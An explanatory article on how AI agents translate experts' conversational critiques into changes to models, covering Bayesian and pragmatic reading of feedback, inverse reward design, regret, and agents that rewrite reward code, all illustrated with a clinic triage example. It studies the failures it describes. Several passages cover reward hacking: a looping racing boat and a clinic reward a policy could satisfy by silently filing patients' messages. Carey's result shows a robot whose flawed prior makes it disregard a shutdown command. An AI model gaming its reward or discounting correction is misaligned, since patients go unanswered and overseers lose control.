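# Learning an Expert's Intent from Conversational Feedback: How AI Agents Refine Models Without an Engineer

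## How an expert's comment becomes a change to a model

Learning from conversational feedback means improving an AI model using comments that people make about its output in ordinary language. The people best able to judge that output are often experts in other fields, such as doctors, lawyers or biochemists, and most of them cannot change the model themselves. Traditionally, an engineer has turned each of their comments into new data, a new formula or a new setting. AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, have begun to do parts of that job.

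The target model is the model the expert wants changed, and a critique is the expert's comment on something that model did. The critique reflects the expert's intent, which is what they would want in every case, including cases nobody has seen yet. A critique is usually a few words about a few cases, so whoever acts on it has to guess the rest of the intent.

In a hypothetical clinic, a model ranks patients' messages and a nurse answers them from the top down. After a week she writes, "you're burying the old messages." She may mean that every message should move up as it waits, that only messages with a medical question should, or that no message should wait more than two days, whatever else comes in. She may also mean that the screen hides a patient's earlier messages under the newest one, in which case the ranking model doesn't need to change.

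### The chain with an engineer in it

*Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners sorted protein structures into groups for a team of biochemists. The practitioners computed a grouping and took it to a meeting, where the biochemists pointed out problems, such as two proteins that did not belong together or a group that was too small. The practitioners treated these remarks as constraints, adjusted the algorithm's settings and computed a new grouping for the next meeting. They found the process so laborious that they later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

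In many projects the engineer changes the objective, a mathematical expression of how well a model does at a goal that people have set (Rudner and Toner, 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise or lower the objective until it reaches a good value. The engineer then shows the retrained model to the expert, who comments again.

Even when an expert's comment is clear, the engineer has to choose how to apply it. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with population size. The engineer can add or remove training examples, restrict the search to models that obey the rule, or penalise models that break it. With a penalty, training minimises L + λR instead of the original error L,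 where R measures how badly the model breaks the rule and λ sets how much R counts. The official never gave a value for λ, so the engineer chooses one and thereby decides how much accuracy to give up to follow the official's rule.

Much of the research on critiques concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's policy as the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The reward function gives the score, or reward, at each step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

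Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that a domain expert and a practitioner typically design reward functions together in real applications, because the expert knows the task but cannot write the function. Their driving example shows how the choice of numbers can introduce a judgement that nobody made. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function ranks it above leaving the car parked. A safety expert could have approved the three scores after seeing that they were in the right order.

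Designers usually check for such mistakes by training a policy on the reward function and watching what the policy does. This takes a lot of computation, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that designers who rely on it may end up with a reward that suits only one algorithm or test environment.

Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, which are measurable properties of behaviour. Each feature's weight is how much it counts. The clinic's model might score each message as w₁ × urgency + w₂ × hours waiting, and sort the list by score. An engineer who thinks the nurse is talking about waiting time would raise w₂ relative to w₁, but her comment doesn't specify by how much.

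### The chain with an agent in it

Meta (2026) has built an assistant for one area of compliance work that draws on more than 200 knowledge files, which record information such as the company's positions and terminology. Separate written procedures set out the steps of an analysis. When an expert corrects the assistant, a group of agents turns the correction into precise edits to files that depend on one another, a task that could take weeks by hand. To find what went wrong, the agents first check whether the assistant could have reached the right conclusion from the files it had. If so, the procedure was at fault; otherwise, knowledge was missing. Agents then draft the smallest edit that would fix the problem, and another agent, which sees the edit but not the reasons for it, looks for contradictions. The system reruns the original case along with a set of older test questions, and a human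 expert reviews the edit before it takes effect.

The first version of this loop misinterpreted experts' comments because it sorted them by conversational form. It treated supplied information as a sign of a gap in the knowledge files, and redirection of the assistant as a sign of a flawed procedure. But an expert who corrects a conclusion may have found either problem, or a question on which experts disagree.

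A support service for users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers faced a similar difficulty. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) point out in *AskALCF* that the same bad answer can come from missing documentation, a failed search, a poor prompt (the written instructions a language model receives), a model error or a broken tool, and that different teams are responsible for the repairs. Experts correct the system's diagnoses and explain their corrections in writing. Those explanations lead to changes in the rules and prompts used for diagnosis, and experts still decide what goes live.

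In both systems, people still write the comments and approve the changes. The agent now carries out the steps in between, following a process that engineers designed.

### What the engineer did besides translating

Engineers had to question experts as well as translate their comments into changes to the model. In one case that Chen and colleagues discuss, a lawyer has only a general sense of what a model that predicts reoffending should not do. The engineer can't work out a change from that alone and has to ask questions, for instance by showing the lawyer pairs of cases and asking for a judgement on each pair.

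*Buildrix* (2026), a set of building-engineering tasks for AI agents, shows how much such questions might help. Agents given a structured request scored 33 to 62 points higher, depending on the model, than agents given the contributor's initial request. An AI reviewer asked 361 clarifying questions. Seven of the eight pilot tasks came from people who described themselves as builders of agents, so inexperience does not explain the gap. The finding concerns instructions for new tasks, but a complaint about an existing model probably leaves out at least as much.

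Engineers also heard from more than one expert. The clinic's doctor might complain that trivial messages now crowd out urgent ones, a week after the nurse complained of the opposite. An engineer who sat in both meetings would notice the conflict, but an agent that handles one comment at a time would miss it unless its designers also gave it the earlier comments. The conflict would still need resolving, and Chen and colleagues observe that any method of combining experts' views favours some over others. Meta's agents check each edit against existing positions and refer disagreements between experts to people.

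The change then had to be tested. A change that lifts the nurse's old messages may push down a new one about chest pain, and only a test on other messages would reveal this. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a score may rise by luck after a worthless edit. Jiang and colleagues therefore use null edits, which should have no effect, to measure how far results move by chance. They accept a real change only if the cases it aimed at improve and the controls stay stable.

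Finally, the engineer could reject a proposed change. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) makes this step an explicit rule for agents that write software, where an expert's correction becomes part of the specification only after an operator approves it. *AskALCF* includes declining a change as a formal decision. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which agents look for datasets that will improve a language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, provides some evidence that having a person approve changes helps. When a human instead of an agent chose which of the datasets found to train on, the results on average matched or beat the strongest agent's on all three base models. That person was selecting data and had no expert's comments to interpret, so the result supports having a human approve changes more than having one translate comments into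 changes.

### Four points where intent can be lost

The process starts with the expert's own wording, but people know more than they put into comments. According to *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (2026), an expert's manual edits to a draft contain expertise that is hard to draw out by prompting alone, and a system that ignores it leaves the expert correcting the same misunderstanding repeatedly. For example, the nurse might move one message up because that patient hardly ever writes, but she would probably never think to say so.

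Next, the agent interprets the comment, and it can make the wrong diagnosis even when the comment is clear enough, as in the first version of Meta's loop. If the interpretation is correct, the agent can still make a mistake when it turns it into an objective or an instruction. For example, an agent that understands that the nurse cares about waiting time must still decide whether to measure it from when a message arrives or from when the clinic last replied, and whether the second day of waiting counts for more than the first.

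The last point is optimisation, the search for whatever scores best. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. A milder version could happen at the clinic. If the objective is to lower the average wait, one good strategy is to put messages that take a minute to answer at the top. The average falls, but the difficult old messages, perhaps the ones the nurse had in mind, move further down the list.

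Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Optimisation can create a gap between the written objective and the system's behaviour. Encoding can create a gap between what the designer wants and the written objective, and so can wording and reading when one person wants something and someone else writes the objective. Further training cannot repair a misread comment, because it only makes the target model better at the wrong task.

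### Where a change can go

The most direct way to apply an expert's comment is to change the code of the reward function. *Eureka* (2023) gave a language model statistics from a training run and asked it to rewrite, rescale or discard parts of the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has one language model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. Their conversation identifies what people might want from the task and which of those wishes the available data can measure, and it produces a small set of features written as Python functions. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Once the features exist, an agent can adjust the weights without changing the code. This is a smaller change, but it cannot account for a concern that no feature measures.

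Some qualities, such as good creative writing, can't be reduced to a formula. For these, a model called a proxy grader can score outputs in the expert's place during training. Training too hard against the grader risks over-optimisation, where the grader's score rises while the expert's falls. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train until this happens, then collect new comments from the expert and update the grader before continuing. They build graders either by putting examples into a language model's prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training its parameters further.

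An agent can also change the training data, adding examples of what the expert wanted or removing examples of what the expert disliked. Or it can leave the target model's parameters unchanged and edit the model's prompts and knowledge files. In the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) count prompting as the lightweight option and warn that retraining a model for new tasks can make it lose old abilities. Meta chose text files because edits to them are "version-controlled, diffable, and reversible", so anyone can see which lines changed and undo the changes. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) turns a correction into a stored rule to prefer one value over another for similar inputs, but demonstrates only a single round.

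| Place of the change | How readable is it? | How reversible is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Programmers can read it; most experts cannot | Easy to restore, but the target model must train again |
| Weights of an objective | A short list of numbers, hard to judge without seeing their effects | Easy to restore; a trained policy must train again |
| Proxy grader | Readable if its examples sit in a prompt, opaque if they have changed its parameters | An earlier version can return, but models trained on the newer one keep its effects |
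| Training data | Each example is readable; their joint effect is not | Requires an earlier copy of the model or new training |
| Prompts and knowledge files | Experts can read them directly | Restoring the old text is enough |

A readable edit may still do harm. In *Buildrix*, the mean score fell from 77 to 74 when agents received the contributor's expert knowledge along with the task. The knowledge raised the score in 40 of 142 matched pairs of runs and lowered it in 59.

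### Drift, stale requests and changes of mind

Feedback rarely ends after one round, and over many rounds the target model can diverge from what the expert wants in ways that look alike from the outside. Intent drift is a growing gap between what the expert wants and what the system pursues. For example, the clinic's agent might slightly overcorrect after each of ten comments, until waiting time outweighs nearly everything else. Stale intent is a request that the expert has withdrawn or replaced but that still affects the result. Suppose the nurse asked for prescription renewals at the top of her list, then withdrew the request because a pharmacist had taken them over. If renewals still head the list because of her old request, that request is stale intent.

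She may also change her mind, and then the model should change too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found domain experts doing the same, and raised the question of how much they were refining their standards and how much they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

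Papers use the term "intent drift" differently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use it for requests that the user has replaced but that still influence an agent's answer, which is stale intent in the sense above. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a study of database queries, uses it for a change in the user's own intent. At least one commitment from before a turn of the conversation must be missing afterwards, so adding a new wish to the old ones does not count. Failure rates for the two are not directly comparable, because the first kind of drift is a model's mistake and the second is a user's decision.

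People do not always announce such decisions. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user's goal can change without notice, sometimes because the agent's own question made the user reconsider. If the clinic's agent asks the nurse whether a billing query should outrank a new rash, she may realise that waiting time matters less to her than she had said. Her next comment will then contradict her first, and the agent has to work out whether it misread her or she changed her mind. Researchers can tell the difference in an experiment if they use a stand-in expert, a program or stronger model whose intent they set themselves. With a real nurse, they have only her comments and behaviour to go on.

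## Theory: what a critique reveals about an objective

The nurse's complaint about buried messages fits several objectives, and an agent has to decide how likely each one is. Researchers usually treat each of the expert's comments as evidence about an objective the agent can't see, which makes some candidates more likely and others less.

Most of them write the objective as a weighted sum of features, R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, where φ₁ and φ₂ measure the features of a behaviour x, such as a ranked list. The agent can measure the features, so what it has to learn is the weights. Bayes' rule gives its belief after a comment:

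P(objective | critique) ∝ P(critique | objective) × P(objective)

P(objective) is the prior, the agent's belief in a candidate objective before the comment. P(critique | objective) is the likelihood, the chance that an expert with that objective would make this comment. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides each product by their sum so that its beliefs add up to 1.

### Three readings of one remark

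Suppose the clinic's agent considers three readings of "you're burying the old messages." The objective may give waiting time too little weight. It may rank elderly patients too low, if "old" referred to the patients. Or the nurse may want a limit on how long any message waits. The agent's priors for these readings are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the likelihoods of her remark under each are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 (all the numbers are invented). The products are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.18, which add up to 0.49. Dividing each by 0.49 gives beliefs of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.37.

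The agent asks whether a message can ever wait too long, and the nurse answers, "Nothing should wait past two days." She probably would not say this unless she wanted a limit.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the remark | Belief after the remark | Likelihood of the answer | Belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time counts too little | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Elderly patients rank too low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
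| No message may pass a time limit | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

An agent that acted on the remark alone would have raised the weight on waiting time, and would have had a 49% chance of misreading her. The mistake would have been hard to spot, because old messages would have moved up the list as she seemed to want. But a higher weight also moves up messages that haven't reached the two-day limit. Suppose urgency runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 1. For a trivial message to outrank a new emergency after 48 hours, each hour of waiting must add more than 10 ÷ 48, or about 0.21, to its score. At that weight, a trivial message that has waited only 30 hours scores over 6 and outranks a new message with an urgency of 6. The limit needs a separate feature, equal to 1 for messages older than two days and 0 for the rest.

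The table leaves out the possibility that the screen hides a patient's earlier messages under the newest one. Leaving out an explanation amounts to giving it a prior of zero, and no evidence can then raise its probability. Even if the nurse complained about the screen every day, the agent would keep adjusting the ranking.

### What a comment refers to

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) used a regression to give an agent its likelihoods. For each remark, the agent estimated a sentiment score ζ, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list f of the features the remark was about. It assumed that ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … plus random noise, and updated its belief about the weights w.

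Finding f is the difficult part, because f depends on the kind of remark. "Good job" is evaluative and refers to whatever the learner has just done. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative and refers to an action the learner didn't take. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive and refers to the feature itself. To see which kinds people use, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth, and he or she sent messages after each round. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

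So the most common kind of feedback means very little without the behaviour it was about. If the nurse says "much better today," the agent should raise the weights on the features that distinguished today's list. A log that keeps her words but not the list loses most of the evidence. If today's list favoured both old messages and elderly patients, her praise raises both weights, even if only one of them pleased her.

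### Literal and pragmatic reading

A literal reader considers only the general meaning of a speaker's words, while a pragmatic reader also asks why the speaker chose them over others. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. Her statement is literally true even if she ate them all, but her friend Bob concludes she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all."

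Pragmatic reading still uses Bayes' rule, but takes its likelihoods from a model of the speaker. A common choice is P(remark | objective) ∝ exp(β × usefulness of the remark), where β sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful thing to say. The reader then gives more weight to objectives that would have made the remark a good choice.

In the game with coloured shapes, Sumers and colleagues compared a literal program with one that had two rough pragmatic rules. If a teacher named something without judging it ("pink circles"), the pragmatic program treated this as approval. If a teacher left a feature out, it lowered that feature's weight. When 148 new participants each taught one of three programs live, the literal program averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they could see their own scores. The rule about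 omissions suits a game in which teachers name the shapes worth collecting. At the clinic it could do harm, because the nurse may not mention urgency if the model already handles it well.

The choice of words also matters when two descriptions fit the same thing. Suppose a customer picks a flight that is both expensive and operated by JetBlue. Her choice alone might suggest that she likes expensive flights, but Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that she said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight." In their model the speaker has two aims, getting the right flight now and explaining her preferences for later:

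P(remark | preferences, options) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that she makes the remark if she only wants to pick out a flight, P_reward is the probability that she makes it if she is describing what she likes, and α sets their relative weights.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up people for a booking game. The customer had eight hidden preference weights and described the best of three flights to an assistant, for up to six rounds. The researchers then measured how often a program could use the customer's remarks to choose her best flight from new sets of three. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the flights she had asked for, 57.8% using only her descriptions, and 59.1% using both. Guessing would give 33%, and a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and nothing about the rest, would have scored about 60%.

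These results come from the 91 games in which the players had understood each other best, so the results might be worse in ordinary conversations. But the small language model that interpreted the remarks picked the flight the customer meant only 74% of the time, and a current model would probably make fewer errors. Some remarks would still be ambiguous even to a better model. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may just be naming the airline to identify a flight.

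Lin and colleagues also noticed that customers repeatedly mentioned the same few strong preferences, while their choices kept providing new information about every feature. An agent at the clinic should therefore record which messages the nurse moves by hand as well as what she says about them.

### When the agent misjudges the speaker

Pragmatic reading goes wrong if the model of the speaker is wrong. A pragmatic agent at the clinic might reason that a nurse with a two-day limit in mind would have mentioned it, and so cut the likelihood of her first remark under that reading from 0.6 to 0.1. But she may have left the limit out only because she was in a hurry. After the first remark, the agent then gives waiting time a probability of 0.74 and the limit only 0.09. Even after she says that nothing should wait past two days, waiting time stays narrowly ahead, at 0.45 to 0.44.

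Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mistake costs at least as much as its opposite. Let H₀ be a person who simply pursues a goal and H₁ a person who acts so as to teach it. Robot R₀ responds as well as possible to H₀, and robot R₁ to H₁. If U is the payoff that person and robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the person it is designed for. The middle one holds because H₁, by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. So taking a teacher literally, U(H₁, R₀), is never worse than interpreting someone who isn't teaching as if they were, U(H₀, R₁).

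The theorem does not show how often each mistake happens. If nearly all experts choose their words carefully, pragmatic reading could still work better. Milli and Dragan therefore analyzed data from 60 people who had moved across a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would study their route. The literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. People seemed to vary in how much they taught, and giving the robot an estimate of each person's style did not help.

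Sumers and his co-authors have a partial reply, which concerns how far ahead a speaker is thinking. They imagine a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. If the tourists will visit only the patch in front of them, the best advice is an instruction, such as to take the spotted red one. If they will go on to other patches alone, a description works better, for example that blue mushrooms are bad. The guide's aim is to maximise

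(1/H) × reward at this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward at future patches

where the horizon H is the number of patches they will visit. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), a listener that assumed too long a horizon read general lessons into advice about a single patch and did worse than a literal listener. That fits Milli and Dragan's warning. But a listener that inferred the horizon along with the weights avoided the problem.

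*How to talk so AI will learn* tested this on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people. They mostly gave instructions when the tourists would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourists would visit more than one. On reward at future patches, a literal listener scored 0.79, listeners that assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91, and the listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.94. It slightly outperformed a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), because people did not follow the theory exactly.

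For comments in words, the evidence favours pragmatic reading as long as the agent stays unsure how much the speaker meant to convey. A route across a grid is a poor stand-in for a comment, because people routinely leave things out of what they say and expect the listener to fill them in. But the mushroom guides chose their advice from menus, and the listener knew every option, whereas an expert's comment can be about anything. When the nurse says "put Mr Hale first," the agent has to work out whether she means today's list or every list, and which of Mr Hale's features she has in mind.

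### Corrections that fit more than one objective

Sometimes the evidence fits several objectives equally well, and no theory of the speaker can distinguish between them. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The same movement also takes the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can reproduce the correction perfectly and still infer the wrong objective.

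Ngui and colleagues simulated a table with a laptop and a cup side by side, where only the laptop mattered. None of their four learning models learned this from corrections to the robot arm. All of them learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, so that only the laptop's position could explain the change. One model now learned something close to the right preference, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and one still failed to connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether users would think to move the laptop.

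Demonstrations have the same weakness, so *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies on corrections in words to find the features that matter. Words can be ambiguous too, but an agent can often resolve the ambiguity with a comparison. If most of the clinic's old messages come from elderly patients, moving those messages to the top will satisfy the nurse whether she cares about waiting time or patients' age. The agent could show her two lists that differ only in where they put a young patient's three-day-old message, and ask which she prefers.

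### Preferences and mistakes

A deeper difficulty is that people's actions don't always reflect what they want. Suppose the nurse usually answers short messages before long ones. She may think quick replies help the most patients, or she may be tired and putting off the harder messages. If she is tired, an agent that learned from her habits would rank short messages first even though that isn't the order she wants.

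Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which stands for everything that turns wishes into actions, biases included. What an observer sees is the resulting policy, p(R). Even an observer who knew that policy perfectly could explain it in many ways:

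- The person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is perfectly bad at getting it.

All three fit the observed behaviour exactly. More data wouldn't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once a program contains the policy, adding "she wants to do exactly this" makes it barely longer. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner in any realistic account also gives the same behaviour with a program of about the same length, so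 simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair." People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The clinic calculation uses one such assumption, that people complain about things they dislike, when it gives "you're burying the old messages" a high likelihood under objectives that favour old messages. This assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that the nurse wants her messages buried.

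It doesn't settle the case of the short messages, though. The agent could ask her, and if she said that she puts off the hard ones when she is tired, most people would believe her. But her answer is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume that what she says on reflection is a better guide to her wishes than what she does at the end of a shift. That assumption seems reasonable for most experts, but someone still has to choose it, and experts have blind spots about their own work.

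### The stated objective as evidence

If comments are only evidence, the agent shouldn't treat the objective it infers from them as final. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this idea into a game. A human and a robot act together, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone who acts as if alone. Both players receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is the set of parameters that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns from what she does.

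Because the human and the robot share a payoff, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and no separate bonus is necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she made two staples, the robot would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

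Experts may do something similar with a model. A nurse who drags one very old message to the top of the list may be making a point about old messages, even though she doesn't think it is the most important message of the day. An agent that treats everything she does as her best attempt at a ranking will misread her.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same thinking to an objective that someone has written down. It describes a designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Then the robot meets lava, which she never considered. Her function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

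Their solution is to ask which true objectives would have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward, test maps) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces on those maps)

This is the pragmatic speaker model again, with a designer as the speaker and a reward function as the remark. On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so Alice's choice of reward is not evidence against the penalty. The robot concludes that it doesn't know how the true reward treats lava, and chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when their sensors had no category for lava. All the robots did worse when they first had to sort the terrain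 into Alice's categories. The literal ones sometimes mistook lava for the target. The others had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on terrain that was already sorted, which made it harder to identify what they didn't know.

If the nurse and an engineer settled on the clinic's weights in ordinary weeks, those weights are weak evidence of what the nurse would want during a flu outbreak that triples the number of messages. An agent that kept track of where each objective came from could notice this and ask the nurse. It could also combine evidence from different weeks. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) similarly combines reward functions that people design separately for several environments, treating each as an observation of a single true reward.

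Solving the cooperative game exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of possible objectives grows, and the original version assumes that the human is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and relaxes the rationality assumption. The game also assumes that the human and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible. A nurse and an agent, for example, would need time to get used to each other.

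Another problem is excessive caution, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this. Questions take up an expert's time, so the agent should ask only when the plausible objectives call for different actions, as they did after the nurse's first remark.

The most serious objection concerns the set of objectives the agent considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) starts from the claim that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence of what the human wants. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes that reason. The robot is then sure of something false, and the command no longer changes what it believes. At the clinic, the agent that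 gave the screen no prior probability is in this position. If the nurse said "stop changing the order," it could take her words as another hint about how to rank messages.

Carey proposes making obedience depend on less of the system, for instance on one small module that engineers have verified, instead of the entire prior and reward function. For an agent that edits a model, the equivalent would be to give the expert an undo function that works on any change, whatever the agent believes about her. A better prior would make errors rarer, but nobody can list every objective an expert might have.

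### A test of preserved intent

One way to check whether an agent has understood an expert would be to compare the weights it inferred with the true ones. This can mislead, because a small error in a weight may reverse an important decision and a large one may change nothing. A better measure is regret, the loss, by the expert's true objective, from following the inferred one:

Regret = V(π*, θ) − V(π̂, θ)

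Here θ is the true objective, π* is the best policy for it, π̂ is the best policy for the inferred objective, and V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π when θ sets the rewards. Both policies are evaluated under θ, so regret is zero only if the agent's misunderstanding does not lower the expected return.

Suppose the nurse's true objective loses a point for every message that waits more than two days. On a busy Monday, the best ranking leaves no message that late, and the ranking with extra weight on waiting time leaves six, so its regret is 6. An agent that inferred a limit of 47 hours would have the objective slightly wrong, but its regret would be 0 if its rankings still left no message past two days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored simulated robots by regret, by the distance between inferred and true rewards, and by how differently the two rewards would make a robot behave.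 The three scores agreed poorly with one another.

Intent covers cases nobody has seen, so regret has to be an average over new cases. The tests with new flights and future mushroom patches measured something close to this. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also implies that if the agent assumes nothing about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, then for any policy it adopts, some possible objective would make its regret at least half the maximum.

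Researchers can calculate regret only when they know the true θ, as they do with a stand-in expert. With a real expert, they can estimate regret, for example by asking her to compare the agent's output with the best alternative anyone can find. The cooperative game also treats θ as fixed. If the nurse drops her two-day limit, regret should be measured by her new objective, so an agent still using the old one can have high regret even if it understood everything she said.

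## Simulation experiments: agents that rewrite reward code

Most research on agents that write reward functions takes place in simulators, where training a policy takes few resources and a bad policy doesn't break anything. Researchers can also check the result against a score, such as how often a robot opens a drawer. But a programmer usually wrote that score for the task, and it may leave out much of what a person watching the robot would want, so an agent can raise the score a great deal without getting closer to anyone's intent.

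### One round of rewriting

The agent first receives a sentence describing the task and a description of the environment, including the quantities a program can read, such as the position of a robot's hand. It then writes a reward function as a short program, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward. The agent receives training statistics, a critique of the policy's behaviour, or both, and revises the program for the next round.

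Suppose the clinic tests its message-ranking model in a simulator. At each step, the policy picks one message for the nurse to answer, and it can also file any number of others away unanswered. The agent's first reward function counts only the urgency of the answered message, from 0 to 10:

```
def reward(answered, waiting):
    return answered.urgency
```

Trivial messages now wait for as long as more urgent ones keep arriving. The nurse looks at a simulated week and says, "Nothing should wait past two days." The agent adds a penalty for each late message still on the list:

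```
def reward(answered, waiting):
    late = sum(m.hours > 48 for m in waiting)
    return answered.urgency - 5 * late
```

The revision follows her words closely, although the agent had to choose the number 5 itself. It also opens a shortcut, because filing a message away removes it from the list. A well-trained policy would file the trivial messages it has no time for just before they turn two days old. No message would then stay on the list past two days, but some patients would never get an answer.

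The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each term added to guide a policy also gives the policy something new to exploit. Another survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that feedback turned into reward code must compile, run and reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two in seconds. The clinic's revised reward compiles and runs but does not reflect the original intent.

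### From scoring behaviour to writing code

In early work, the language model gave the rewards itself. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user described the desired behaviour, or gave a few examples of it, once before training. OpenAI's GPT-3 then judged whether the policy had behaved that way, and its yes or no became a reward of 1 or 0. In a game where two players bargain over books, hats and balls, GPT-3 was given three examples of a style such as "stubborn". Its answers matched the researchers' definitions 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a conventional model trained on the same examples. In a simpler game, GPT-3's accuracy dropped by about 32% when a single example came without the user's explanation.

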